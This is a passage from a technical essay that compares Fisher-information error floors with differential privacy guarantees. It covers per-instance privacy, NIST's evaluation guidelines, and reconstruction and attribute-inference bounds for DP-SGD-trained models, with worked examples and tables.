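Like η, α_i is a movement divided by the noise. But η measures how fast the release moves when a record changes slightly, while α_i measures how far it moves when the record is removed. In the small town, with δ = 10⁻⁵, ε_i is about 0.5 for an ordinary resident and above 5,000 for the richest, so per-instance privacy reveals the outlier, which Fisher information in dollars did not.

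ε_i can also be low for someone whose η is high. In the insurer's model of medical costs, the 95-year-old's costs were exactly as predicted, so removing that customer would not move the fitted line and ε_i is zero. Yet this customer had the lowest floors for age and cost of the three compared. An attacker learns nothing about whether the customer is in the data, but one who already knows that they are can learn something about their record. To cover attribute inference, the holder would need ε_i for every value the record might have taken, as ordinary differential privacy requires.

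The usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD treats every gradient as if it were as long as clipping allows. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) tracks the actual gradients and shows that privacy loss varies between people, and that examples with a higher final training loss generally have a higher ε_i. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) finds that many examples have much better protection than the worst-case figure implies, because similar records produce similar gradients and can stand in for one another. Hannun and colleagues found no such simple link between loss and η, which was sometimes high for images the model predicted almost perfectly.

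Like η, a person's figure depends on everyone's data, so publishing it can leak information. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) gives a way to release these figures privately for models that minimise a total loss over the training data. A holder can also act on the figures automatically with individual privacy filters, which Feldman and Zrnic developed in 2021 and *Private-RAG* (2025) describes. These filters track each record's accumulated privacy loss and exclude the record from further computation once it has used up its budget.

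Asiaee and colleagues instead reduce the influence of outliers from the start. Their method spends a tenth of the privacy budget on noisy scores of how unusual each record is, then gives unusual records less weight when it fits a model that generates synthetic data. Differential privacy also covers these weights, whereas Hannun and colleagues compute theirs directly from the private records. It does not cover the setting that controls how sharply the weights fall, which Asiaee and colleagues tuned on held-out records without accounting for the privacy loss.

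On simulated data with planted outliers and ε = 4, reducing the weight of unusual records lowered the attacker's advantage against the most unusual 10% of records only slightly, from 0.760 to 0.728, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results on three real datasets were mixed. The reweighting also makes the synthetic data less accurate for the people those records describe, who may belong to groups that the data already represent poorly.

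## How differential privacy compares on the same release

A data holder who adds Gaussian noise to a table of ages can describe its privacy with a Cramér–Rao floor or with differential privacy (DP). For the table with 30 years of noise, the floor looks reassuring and the DP figure looks alarming because they measure different things.

### What ε means for one person

Suppose an attacker knows every record except one and is weighing two possibilities for it, A and B. The attacker's odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. By Bayes' rule, seeing the release changes the odds as follows:

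$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\Pr[\text{release}\mid A]}{\Pr[\text{release}\mid B]} .$$

With δ = 0, DP keeps the last factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every pair of records and every possible output. The attacker's odds therefore change by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts by giving A a chance of 1 in 10,000 can end up at no more than about 2.7 in 10,000, and one who starts at 38% can end up at no more than about 62%.

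That rise of 24 percentage points is the largest possible at ε = 1. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, prove that the attacker's belief cannot change by more than (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). Their result answers the criticism that DP limits only the relative risk of disclosure, when people care about the absolute risk. They also prove that any release that keeps beliefs within the odds limit, for every dataset, person and prior, satisfies DP with δ = 0. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that the change in belief is a better guide for a data holder than the final belief, because an attacker may have been nearly certain before the release.

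The odds limit gives ε an operational meaning. Farokhi and Sandberg objected that the literature offered neither such a meaning nor a systematic way to choose ε. The odds limit also covers biased attackers, yes-or-no attributes and near-exact guesses, none of which the Cramér–Rao floor covers.

A δ above zero makes it harder to state the limit on how far a release can shift someone's belief. Kazan and colleagues imagine employees answering whether they feel supported by their manager, who then receives noised counts with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee answered no. With δ = 0, that belief would stay between 48% and 52%. With δ = 10⁻⁷, Kazan and colleagues show that it stays in that range with a probability of at least 99%. The probability of leaving the range can be greater than δ because the definition also allows outputs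 that break the limit by a tiny amount much more often.

### What an attacker learns from other people's data

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a health insurer that learns from a clinical study that smoking is linked to lung disease, then raises premiums for smokers, including those who were not in the study. No useful study could prevent this, so Kasiviswanathan and Smith ask how much the insurer's conclusions depend on one participant's record.

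Differential privacy (DP) limits the difference between an attacker's beliefs after the real release and the beliefs the same attacker would have formed if the holder had replaced one person's record with a default value. With δ = 0, the probability that the attacker gives to any possible dataset differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε), or 1.22 at ε = 0.1. One factor of e^ε comes from the probability of the release under that dataset, and the other from the average of that probability over all the datasets the attacker considers possible. The bound holds for every prior, including those in which people's records are related. A similar result holds for (ε, δ)-DP when δ is below about ε² divided by the number of people.

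Related records make the result less meaningful in practice. If the age table includes twins and the attacker knows it, replacing one twin's record leaves the other twin's noised age in the table. The attacker can still use that age to estimate the first twin's, but under the comparison this counts as learning from someone else's data.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain the Census Bureau's guarantees in the same way. They imagine replacing the census response of Jessie, a 52-year-old Hispanic Asian woman, with that of a 60-year-old white man. Anything an attacker could still infer about Jessie after this change must come from other information, such as the make-up of her community. In their view, an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if the person's own record caused it. A study of smoking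 and cancer that ended in 1972 therefore cannot have breached the privacy of a smoker born later, even if it raises that person's insurance premiums.

The Cramér–Rao bound does not prevent such inferences either. Anyone can use the insurer's published model of medical costs to predict that a 50-year-old costs $500 more than average, with a typical error of about $2,000. That error is half the $4,000 floor the bound sets for estimating a 50-year-old customer's costs. The prediction does not violate the bound, because it is biased for anyone whose costs are unusual. It works equally well for people who were never customers.

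### Why neither measure implies the other

Both measures depend on how the probability of a release changes with the private value. The Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, which compares two separate values θ and θ + h, uses the average of (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of the two probabilities. Statisticians call this average the chi-squared divergence, χ². For a small step h, r is approximately 1 plus h times the score, so

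$$I(\theta)=\lim_{h\to0}\frac{\chi^2\big(p_{\theta+h}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)}{h^2} .$$

Guo and colleagues write this limit without dividing by the squared step, but the divergence alone always shrinks to zero.

DP with δ = 0 keeps the likelihood ratio r between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so χ² is at most (e^ε − 1)². This bound is the same whether the step h is one day or 100 years, so the resulting bound on χ²/h², and therefore on Fisher information, grows without limit as h shrinks. Fisher information, by contrast, measures how quickly the release changes near the true value but does not limit the total change over a long distance.

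Adding Gaussian noise to unbounded data keeps Fisher information finite but does not provide differential privacy. If a holder adds noise with a standard deviation of $5,000 to each income, the Cramér–Rao floor on the standard deviation of any unbiased estimate is $5,000 for everyone. But two incomes that are far enough apart produce published numbers whose distributions barely overlap, so the release does not satisfy (ε, δ)-DP for any finite ε, even if δ is as large as 0.99. If the holder caps incomes at a maximum chosen in advance, Gaussian noise does satisfy (ε, δ)-DP.

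For the opposite case, suppose a private value x lies between 0 and 1, and the holder publishes a single random bit that equals 1 with probability

$$q(x)=\tfrac12+0.1\sin(100x).$$

The probabilities of a 1 and a 0 are both always between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither output can be more than 1.5 times as likely for one person as for another. This gives ε = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If q(x) is the probability of a 1, the Fisher information of the random bit is q′(x)²/(q(1 − q)). At x = 0 the slope is 10, so the Fisher information is 100/0.25 = 400, and the Cramér–Rao lower bound on the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate of x is only 0.05.

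If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the attacker's typical error is about 0.29 with or without the bit, even though that floor suggests the attacker might locate x quite precisely. The Fisher information is high because the probability changes quickly with x, but the probability rises and falls so often that the attacker cannot tell from the bit which part of the range x is in. Replacing 100 with 1,000 in the formula would multiply the Fisher information by 100 and leave ε unchanged.

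A high Cramér–Rao bound can make a release look safe even when distant values are easy to tell apart. A low bound can make a harmless release look dangerous, though the first error is worse for the people in the data.

### Versions of differential privacy that scale with distance

ε does limit Fisher information if we require nearby values to be harder to tell apart than distant ones. Ke, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Cramér-Rao Lower Bound*, use such a definition, a form of what researchers often call metric differential privacy:

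$$\Pr[M(y)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon\lVert y-y'\rVert}\,\Pr[M(y')\in S] .$$

Here ε is a rate, such as 0.05 per year of age. The logarithm of the probability can change by at most ε per unit, so the score always lies between −ε and ε. Its average square is therefore at most ε², and an unbiased estimate has a standard error of at least 1/ε. For K private values, Ke and colleagues show that the trace of the Fisher information matrix is at most Kε².

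Laplace noise meets this limit exactly. With a scale of 21.2 years, ε is 1/21.2 ≈ 0.047 per year and the floor is 21.2 years. Over the whole range from 0 to 100, the rate adds up to 4.7, the ordinary ε for the same noise. For the random bit, the rate is about 20.4 per unit, and its square, 417, is above the Fisher information of 400, as the limit requires.

Ke and colleagues describe their definition as consistent with most earlier work, because the usual noise mechanisms produce outputs that are harder to tell apart as two values get closer. But the definition is stronger than ordinary DP at short distances, and their result needs that extra strength, as the random bit shows.

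Gaussian noise has no finite rate, because its score grows without limit as the published number moves away from the true value. A distance-scaled version of Rényi differential privacy (RDP) does cover Gaussian noise. It requires the Rényi divergence of every order α to be at most αρh² when the true values are a distance h apart. For small h the divergence is approximately αI(θ)h²/2, so the Fisher information is at most 2ρ. Gaussian noise has ρ = 1/(2σ²), so this bound equals its Fisher information, 1/σ².

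Ordinary DP also limits a different Fisher information, the information that a person's randomised answer carries about the population. Barnes, Chen and Özgür (2020), in *Fisher information under local differential privacy*, study local DP, in which people randomise their own records before sending them to anyone. Let I₀ be the most information that an honest answer carries about the population in any one direction. They prove that the total information in a randomised answer is at most

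$$I_0\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\quad\text{and also at most}\quad I_0\,e^{\varepsilon} .$$

For a survey that estimates a population's mean age, a randomised answer at ε = 0.1 carries at most 1.1% of the information in an honest one, so the survey needs at least 90 times as many people. At ε = 0.5 it needs at least 2.4 times as many. Above ε ≈ 0.69 both limits exceed the information in an honest answer, so they don't constrain the estimate of a single mean. They remain useful when a survey estimates many quantities at once. If an honest answer carries the same information about each of 1,000 quantities, a randomised answer at ε = 1 carries at most 0.27% of the total.

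The limit holds for populations but not for individual records, because changing the population's mean only changes the mix of records that people randomise. If x followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the ups and downs of the random bit would average out, and the bit would reveal almost nothing about the mean of x. This averaging does not happen when an attacker wants to learn one person's x. A data holder should therefore not cite the result of Barnes and colleagues as a limit on what an attacker can learn about someone's record.

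### An error floor from Rényi differential privacy

RDP of order 2 gives a floor on an unbiased attacker's error even without scaling by distance, as Guo and colleagues showed in 2022. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so a release that satisfies RDP of order 2 with parameter ε has χ² of at most e^ε − 1 between any two records. The Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound then gives, for any possible value a distance h from the true one,

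$$\operatorname{Var}(g)\;\ge\;\frac{h^2}{\chi^2}\;\ge\;\frac{h^2}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} .$$

If values run from 0 to M, everyone has some possible value at least M/2 away from their own. Setting h = M/2 gives a floor for everyone:

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)\;\ge\;\frac{M^2}{4\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)} .$$

Guo and colleagues get their floor of almost 20 years from this, using a range of 100 years and ε = 2. The floor is higher for people near the ends of the range. For example, comparing a 95-year-old with a newborn gives 38 years.

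Like the Cramér–Rao bound, this variance floor applies only to unbiased attackers. For a biased attacker, the floor is multiplied by γ², where γ is the slowest rate at which the average guess rises with the true value. An attacker who guesses 0.31 times the published age plus 0.69 times 40 has γ = 0.31, so at ε = 2 the floor on the standard deviation of the guess falls to about 6 years.

Unlike the Cramér–Rao floor, the Rényi floor does not need the release to change smoothly with the private value. But it can be far too low, as it was for trained models.

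The table of ages shows why. If the holder first caps ages at 100, the Rényi parameter of order 2 is M²/σ² = 10,000/900 = 11.1, which gives a floor of 0.2 years, although the true floor for an unbiased attacker is 30 years. The next table gives the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins floor when we use the actual divergence between two ages a given distance apart.

| Distance between the two ages | Floor on an unbiased attacker's error |
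|---|---|
| 1 year | 30.0 years |
| 10 years | 29.2 years |
| 30 years | 22.9 years |
| 50 years | 12.9 years |
| 100 years | 0.4 years |

Comparing ages that are far apart gives a weak floor, because the attacker can easily tell them apart. The Rényi floor uses the most distant pair, 0 and 100. It must also hold for a 50-year-old, who is only 50 years from either end, so it falls by another half, to 0.2 years.

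Guo and colleagues show that the floor for noised values is within a factor of four of the true variance when the range is narrow, but falls to zero as the range grows. A holder who adds Gaussian noise can avoid this by stating the Rényi parameter as a function of the distance h, here h²/900. Anyone can then recover the 30-year floor by letting h shrink to zero.

### The table of ages under both measures

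The table below applies both measures to three releases about ages between 0 and 100. The attacker knows everyone else's age. The advantage is how much better than chance the attacker can tell apart two ages 40 years apart, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Release | Cramér–Rao floor | Rényi ε, order 2 | Floor from Rényi ε | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Advantage, 40 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
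| Each age, noise of 30 years | 30 years | 11.1 | 0.2 years | 19 | 0.50 |
| Mean of 1,000 ages, noise of 0.1 years | 100 years | 1.0 | 38 years | 4.4 | 0.16 |
| Each age, noise of 373 years | 373 years | 0.07 | 183 years | 1 | 0.04 |

The first row is the release with the reassuring Cramér–Rao floor. At ε = 19, the attacker's odds can change by a factor of up to about 200 million, which is no practical limit. But that figure is for telling a newborn from a 100-year-old, using published numbers that the holder would almost never produce.

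Suppose instead that the attacker wants to know whether someone is 30 or 70 and considers both equally likely. The best guess is right 75% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.50. About one time in six, the published number makes the attacker more than 90% sure of the right answer. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* treats this kind of decision as a hypothesis test with two kinds of error. An attacker who wrongly guesses "70" for only 5% of 30-year-olds can correctly identify 38% of 70-year-olds.

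For two ages five years apart, the advantage is only 0.07. The release therefore hides small differences in age well, such as whether someone is 50 or 55, but hides large ones poorly, such as whether someone is a child or a pensioner. This can't be seen from the 30-year floor or from ε = 19.

The third row shows how much accuracy applying DP to every record separately loses. Noise of 373 years gives ε = 1, but the mean of 10,000 published ages would then typically be off by 3.7 years. A holder who needs only the mean can get the same ε by publishing it with noise of 0.04 years, because one person can change a mean of 10,000 ages by at most 0.01 years.

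### What NIST's guidelines accept

NIST, the US standards institute, published final guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations evaluate claims about differential privacy. The draft version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), lists five forms of the guarantee: DP with δ = 0, (ε, δ)-DP, Rényi DP, zero-concentrated DP and Gaussian DP. Zero-concentrated DP limits the Rényi divergence at every order at once, and Gaussian DP compares the attacker's task to telling apart two Gaussian distributions. None of the five is based on Fisher information. NIST says its changes to the draft made the language more precise.

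Near and Darais prefer the last three forms for releases with many statistics or for repeated computations such as model training. They recommend avoiding (ε, δ)-DP as a design target where possible, because its δ allows a complete disclosure in rare cases. Holders can convert all the other forms to (ε, δ)-DP for comparison, usually with δ = 10⁻⁵, but should publish the original parameters too.

The draft describes ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values up to 20, but Near and Darais warn that the higher of these do not always give meaningful privacy. By this standard the age table, at ε = 19, would need a specific justification, even though its Cramér–Rao floor is larger than the spread of ages in the population. Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist and co-author of the final guidelines, says there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with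 usefulness."

A small ε is also not enough if the guarantee covers the wrong unit of data. Near and Darais give the example of a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. If DP applies to each purchase separately, an attacker may still tell whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If it applies to everything one customer buys, it limits that inference too. A Cramér–Rao floor also requires choosing what to protect. In the clinic's table, the floor is much lower for a patient's average weight than for a single week's weight. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a person's data by default.

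The draft also warns that differential privacy "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you." For example, if most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can guess that a particular Joe does.

Kifer and colleagues set out three technical requirements for privacy accounting. The system must assume that the attacker knows how the release works, later processing must not increase the stated loss, and the losses from several releases must add up to a total. Fisher information meets the last two, but meets the first only if the holder chooses the noise without looking at the data. A holder could therefore use Fisher information to keep a consistent internal record of what each release reveals, but would still need a separate DP figure to make a claim under the NIST guidelines.

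## Error bounds derived from differentially private training

Differential privacy limits every attacker, whether or not their estimator is biased, but it does so by bounding probability ratios. A data holder usually wants to know how accurately someone could reconstruct a record or guess an attribute. The holder can work this out from the privacy parameters and an estimate of how well the attacker would do without the release.

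### The chance of a close guess

Balle and colleagues define reconstruction robustness as a limit on the probability that an informed adversary's guess lands within a set distance of the target's record, averaged over the noise and a prior for that record. The baseline κ is the probability that the best fixed guess, made without the release, lands within the same distance. For the population in the age table, that guess is 40, which is within five years of a person's age about 20% of the time.

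If the release satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then

$$\Pr[\text{success}]\;\le\;\kappa\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

To see why, suppose the holder replaced the target's record with a default one. The release would then contain nothing about the target, so no attack could succeed with probability above κ. Using the real record instead multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, including the set that leads the attacker to a successful guess. This argument does not assume that the attacker is unbiased.

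The probability of guessing within five years of the true value is at most 54% at ε = 1. At ε = 2 the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The limit is much stronger when the attacker knows little about a record with many numbers. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only that a list of d numbers has length at most 1. A fixed guess then has a 0.5^d chance of landing within 0.5 of the true list. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that chance is about 10⁻²³⁶, and even ε = 100 can multiply it by at most about 10⁴³. Balle and colleagues suggest this may explain why models with a very large ε resisted their attacks.

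But real attackers know what digits look like, so their baseline is far higher. Balle and colleagues also prove a converse, that a release must satisfy differential privacy if it sufficiently limits exact reconstruction for every prior containing just two candidate records. A holder who relies on a large ε therefore also relies on an assumption about what the attacker doesn't know.

### One formula for several attacks

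Kulynych and colleagues get a tighter limit by using more than a single ε. Imagine a test that tries to tell whether a release came from the dataset with the target's real record or with a default record. For a test that raises a false alarm with probability α, the trade-off curve f(α) is the lowest possible probability of missing the real record. For a release about which the holder knows only ε and δ,

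$$f(\alpha)=\max\{0,\;1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\;e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\alpha)\}.$$

Kulynych and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr[\text{success}]\;\le\;1-f(\text{baseline}).$$

The proof counts a successful guess as a detection of the real record. The guess succeeds with probability at most the baseline when the data contain the default record, and at most 1 − f(baseline) when they contain the real one.

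The same formula covers attribute inference, reconstruction and re-identification, and only the baseline changes. For re-identification, the attacker must produce a description that fits the target and nobody else in the data, such as the only Colombian woman over 60 who speaks Mandarin. The baseline is the chance that such a description would fit the target without the release.

If half the people in a dataset have a disease, the baseline is 50%. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the last term of f(0.5) is the largest, at 0.18, so an attacker guesses a person's disease status correctly at most 82% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues also prove a tighter version for attributes with two possible values, which lowers the limit to 73%.

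Both figures are too pessimistic if the holder used Gaussian noise, because ε and δ give only part of its trade-off curve. If changing one record can move the release by at most μ standard deviations of the noise, the exact curve gives

$$\Pr[\text{success}]\;\le\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{baseline})+\mu\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. The version for two possible values gives Φ(μ/2) when both are equally likely. The next table shows the highest possible share of correct guesses about a disease status coded 0 or 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

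| Noise | General bound from ε and δ | Two-value bound from ε and δ | General bound from the exact curve | Two-value bound from the exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 3.73 (ε = 1) | 82% | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| σ = 1 (ε = 4.4) | 99% | 99% | 84% | 69% |

The best attack at σ = 1 guesses correctly 69% of the time, so the last column is exact. A holder who kept only ε and δ would conclude that the release barely protects anyone.

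Secrets that are harder to guess in advance have much stronger protection. Suppose the secret is a four-digit licence plate and all 10,000 combinations are equally likely. With Gaussian noise at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 2. Multiplying the 0.01% baseline by e^ε, about 22,000, gives a bound above 100%, so that factor alone gives no limit. A version of Balle and colleagues' bound for zero-concentrated DP limits the attacker's chance of guessing the plate to 7.2%, and the exact trade-off curve for Gaussian noise limits it to 4.3%. With the same noise, an attacker could guess an evenly split yes-or-no attribute correctly 84% of the time.

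A tighter analysis lets the holder add less noise for the same privacy guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and required that no attacker's chance of success rise by more than 15 percentage points. Their bound met this target with about 20% less noise than an analysis based on Rényi differential privacy (RDP) needed, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

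The holder still has to choose a baseline. Kulynych and colleagues describe two attackers who want to learn a patient's HIV status. One has no particular target and guesses from the prevalence in the population. The other first looks up the target's demographic details, which gives a higher baseline for some patients. Kulynych and colleagues warn against quoting the risk only for the first attacker, because this could make a release look safer than it is.

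For releases that anyone can attack, they recommend using the largest gain in an attacker's success rate over any baseline. This gain equals the total variation distance between the release distributions, which is 38 percentage points for Gaussian noise with μ = 1.

### Two training runs with the same ε

For DP-SGD, the trade-off curve depends on the number of steps, the noise multiplier and the fraction of the data used in each step. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, estimate the limit on reconstruction directly from these settings. They draw many samples of pure noise, compute how much more probable each sample would be if the target's record had been present, and keep the fraction κ with the highest ratios. The average of these ratios, multiplied by κ, is the highest possible chance of success. With a million samples, they put the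 error of this estimate below about 0.01.

Kulynych and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, this method would give the same answer as their formula. Hayes and colleagues also built an attack that comes close to the limit. The attacker knows every other training image, sees every noised gradient, and has a shortlist of ten candidates that includes the target. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced at each step and measures how well it aligns with the noised gradient. The attacker then guesses the candidate with the best total alignment.

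Hayes and colleagues tested this on a large image classifier whose last layer they trained privately on CIFAR-10. The model's accuracy was 62% at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 10 and 91% at ε = 100, compared with 94% without privacy. At all three settings, the attack's success was close to the limit. The earlier bound from RDP guaranteed no protection at ε = 10 or 100.

Hayes and colleagues' most useful result for a data holder comes from MNIST models that all satisfied the same differential privacy guarantee, with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They trained each model for 100 steps and adjusted the noise to suit the fraction of the data used at each step.

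| Share of the data used at each step | Limit on the attacker's success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

Guessing at random from the shortlist would succeed 10% of the time. The attacker's possible gain from the release is therefore about two and a half times as large in the second row, even though both models have the same ε. A holder who wants to prevent reconstruction should calculate the limit for the actual training settings.

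### Many targets at once

The limits so far apply to one person. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of people an attacker could expose with the same release. It covers attackers who have a different prior for each target and who may count a near miss as a success.

Let κ_i be the chance that the attacker's guess about person i would succeed without the release. With δ = 0, the number of successes is no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads from independent coins, where coin i comes up heads with probability

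$$\beta_i=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/\kappa_i}.$$

This is the attacker's probability of success when their odds increase by a factor of e^ε, the most that differential privacy allows. At ε = 1, it is 40% for a guess within five years of someone's age, compared with 54% from κe^ε. For any attribute with a baseline of 50%, it is 73% at the same ε.

If an attacker uses a release with ε = 1 to guess the disease status of 100 unrelated people, each with a 50% baseline chance of having the disease, the expected number of correct guesses is at most 73. The chance of 85 or more correct guesses is below 1%. This second bound rules out a release that occasionally exposes everyone together, which limits on each person's risk alone would not.

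The theorem requires the targets' records to be independent, so it would not cover the twins in the age table. A release with δ above zero adds about δ times the number of targets to the chance of reaching any given number of successes. For 10,000 targets at δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 10 percentage points. For a single target and Gaussian noise, Swanberg and colleagues find that their limit is lower than Kulynych and colleagues' at every privacy level they tested.

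All these bounds hold against informed adversaries, who know every record except the target. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, extend reconstruction robustness to an attacker who knows only the distribution the dataset came from. They argue that the usual adversary is often far too strong to help in choosing realistic privacy parameters, and they analyse the Israeli Ministry of Health's differentially private release of birth data as an example. A bound for their weaker attacker can justify adding less noise, but it no longer applies if an attacker does know the other records.

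Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) consider a different attacker in *Understanding disclosure risk in differential privacy with applications to noise calibration and auditing*. This attacker has extra information about the particular target, according to *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Henry Bourne and Robert Allison, October 2026). Guerra-Balboa and colleagues bound how much the target's participation raises the chance of a close guess.

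This bound uses the collision probability, the chance that two records drawn independently from the prior are the same, instead of the baseline. The two are equal only when every value is equally likely. For a disease that affects one person in ten, the best blind guess is right 90% of the time, but the collision probability is 82%. A holder therefore can't use a baseline from another method directly in this bound.

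### From bits of information to an average error

For records such as photographs, where even a partial reconstruction can do harm, Bourne and Allison instead use three steps to derive a lower bound on the mean squared error of any attacker, biased or unbiased, against a model trained with DP-SGD.

The derivation first caps the information, in bits, that training reveals about one person's record to an attacker who knows all the other records and sees the model's parameters after every training step. For a step that uses a fraction q of the data and has noise multiplier σ, the cap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, which is the average logarithm of their probability ratio. One distribution is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The other is the same noise with its mean moved to 1 with probability q, which is what happens when the step includes a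 person whose gradient is as long as clipping allows. The caps for all the steps add up to a total cap γ.

The cap is 0.72/σ² bits per step when every step uses all the data, and much lower when each step uses a small fraction of it. Bourne and Allison trained a classifier on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, for 4,400 steps that each used 2.3% of the data. At ε = 16, training revealed at most 5.1 bits about each photograph, or about 0.001 bits per step.

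The second step measures how uncertain the attacker is before training. Differential entropy, written h, extends entropy to continuous quantities and rises as the possible values spread out. Pixels take only 256 values, so Bourne and Allison add Gaussian noise to the images in their analysis, calculate the entropy of the result, and subtract the exact error that the noise contributes. The final error floor therefore applies to the original images, whereas the one that Maeng and colleagues calculated from the van Trees inequality applied only to blurred images.

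The third step joins the other two through rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how accurately a limited number of bits can describe something. For a record of m numbers and any guess x̂,

$$E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{m}{2\pi e}\,2^{\,2(h-\gamma)/m}.$$

For a single number with a Gaussian prior, each bit can therefore at most halve the typical error. If the prior standard deviation of an age is 20 years, publishing the age with 30 years of Gaussian noise reveals 0.27 bits about it. The error floor is 20 × 2^(−0.27), or 16.6 years. The best attacker achieves this error, and the van Trees inequality gives the same floor.

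That calculation uses the actual ages in the population. Bourne and Allison's cap uses only the noise and the largest possible influence of one record. For ages from 0 to 100, measured from 50, the cap is 2 bits, which lowers the floor to 5 years. The cap is valid, but it is computed as if everyone were a newborn or a 100-year-old.

### What the floor guarantees for photographs

Estimating the entropy of a whole photograph would take an enormous number of images. Bourne and Allison therefore use a rotation to mix each image's pixel values without changing squared error, then split the result into blocks of at most 32 numbers. They estimate the blocks' average entropy from tens of thousands of images and subtract a margin so that the floor holds with 95% confidence. The estimator also tends to underestimate entropy, which lowers the floor and makes it safer.

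For a model that classifies CelebA faces as male or female, the table gives the floors as shares of the root-mean-square error of a blind guess. One column measures error in pixels and the other in LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Hwang and colleagues also used.

| ε | Information cap | Error floor, pixels | Error floor, LPIPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.89 | 0.94 | 92.3% |
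| 8 | 1.8 bits | 0.70 | 0.80 | 95.7% |
| 16 | 5.1 bits | 0.51 | 0.59 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 bits | 0.13 | 0.17 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 bits | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

At ε = 16, which *How to DP-fy ML* would class as a weak guarantee, the model's accuracy is one percentage point below the 97.1% it reaches without privacy, and an attacker's error is still at least half that of a blind guess. This minimum error is about 36 grey levels on the original pixel scale of 0 to 255. It does not guarantee anonymity, because the person would probably still be recognisable if the error looked like random grain.

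At ε = 8, the lower bound on pixel error is between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four datasets that Bourne and Allison tested, but the loss of accuracy varies widely.

| Dataset at ε = 8 | Error floor, pixels | Accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75 | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 65.5% | 90.5% |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| ImageNette | 0.68 | 60.3% | 77.9% |

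Bourne and Allison did not tune the learning rate for each privacy level, so a holder might lose less accuracy than this.

### How far real attacks are from the floor

To test the floor, Bourne and Allison ran a version of Hayes and colleagues' attack on Schwethelm and colleagues' model, whose gradient is a copy of the input image. Their attacker has tens of thousands of similar images, not including the target, and guesses the average of these images, weighted by how well each explains the noised gradients.

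On CelebA, with the information capped at 8 bits, the attack's pixel error was 0.77 of the blind error after a single step on all the data. It was 0.84 after 100 steps that each used 2% of the data, where the attacker doesn't know which steps included the target. The floor was 0.37. No attack's average error fell below the floor at any setting, but the errors for some of the 100 individual targets did. At the lowest information cap, this happened for 9% to 40% of targets. Individual errors can fall below the floor because it limits only the average over the population.

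To find out why the gap was so large, Bourne and Allison built a release that uses its bits as efficiently as possible. Instead of training a model, the holder prepares 256 representative images and publishes, in 8 bits, which one is closest to the target. The table compares this release with DP-SGD on MNIST, again capped at 8 bits.

| Quantity | Share of the blind error |
|---|---|
| Bourne and Allison's floor | 0.40 |
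| Floor for the efficient release, counting only the bits that reach each block | 0.66 |
| Best guess from the efficient release | 0.69 |
| Attack on one step of DP-SGD with all the data | 0.85 |
| Attack on 100 steps of DP-SGD with 2% of the data each | 0.92 |

The first gap is the largest identifiable source of slack. The bound treats all 8 bits as available to every block of numbers, although the same bits cannot fully describe every block. The rate–distortion step loses almost nothing, since 0.66 and 0.69 are nearly equal.

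The remaining gap exists because DP-SGD leaks a little information about the whole gradient, which is much less useful to an attacker than the name of the nearest image. A better attack might close some of this gap, so a holder should not count on it as extra protection.

### What the holder has to supply

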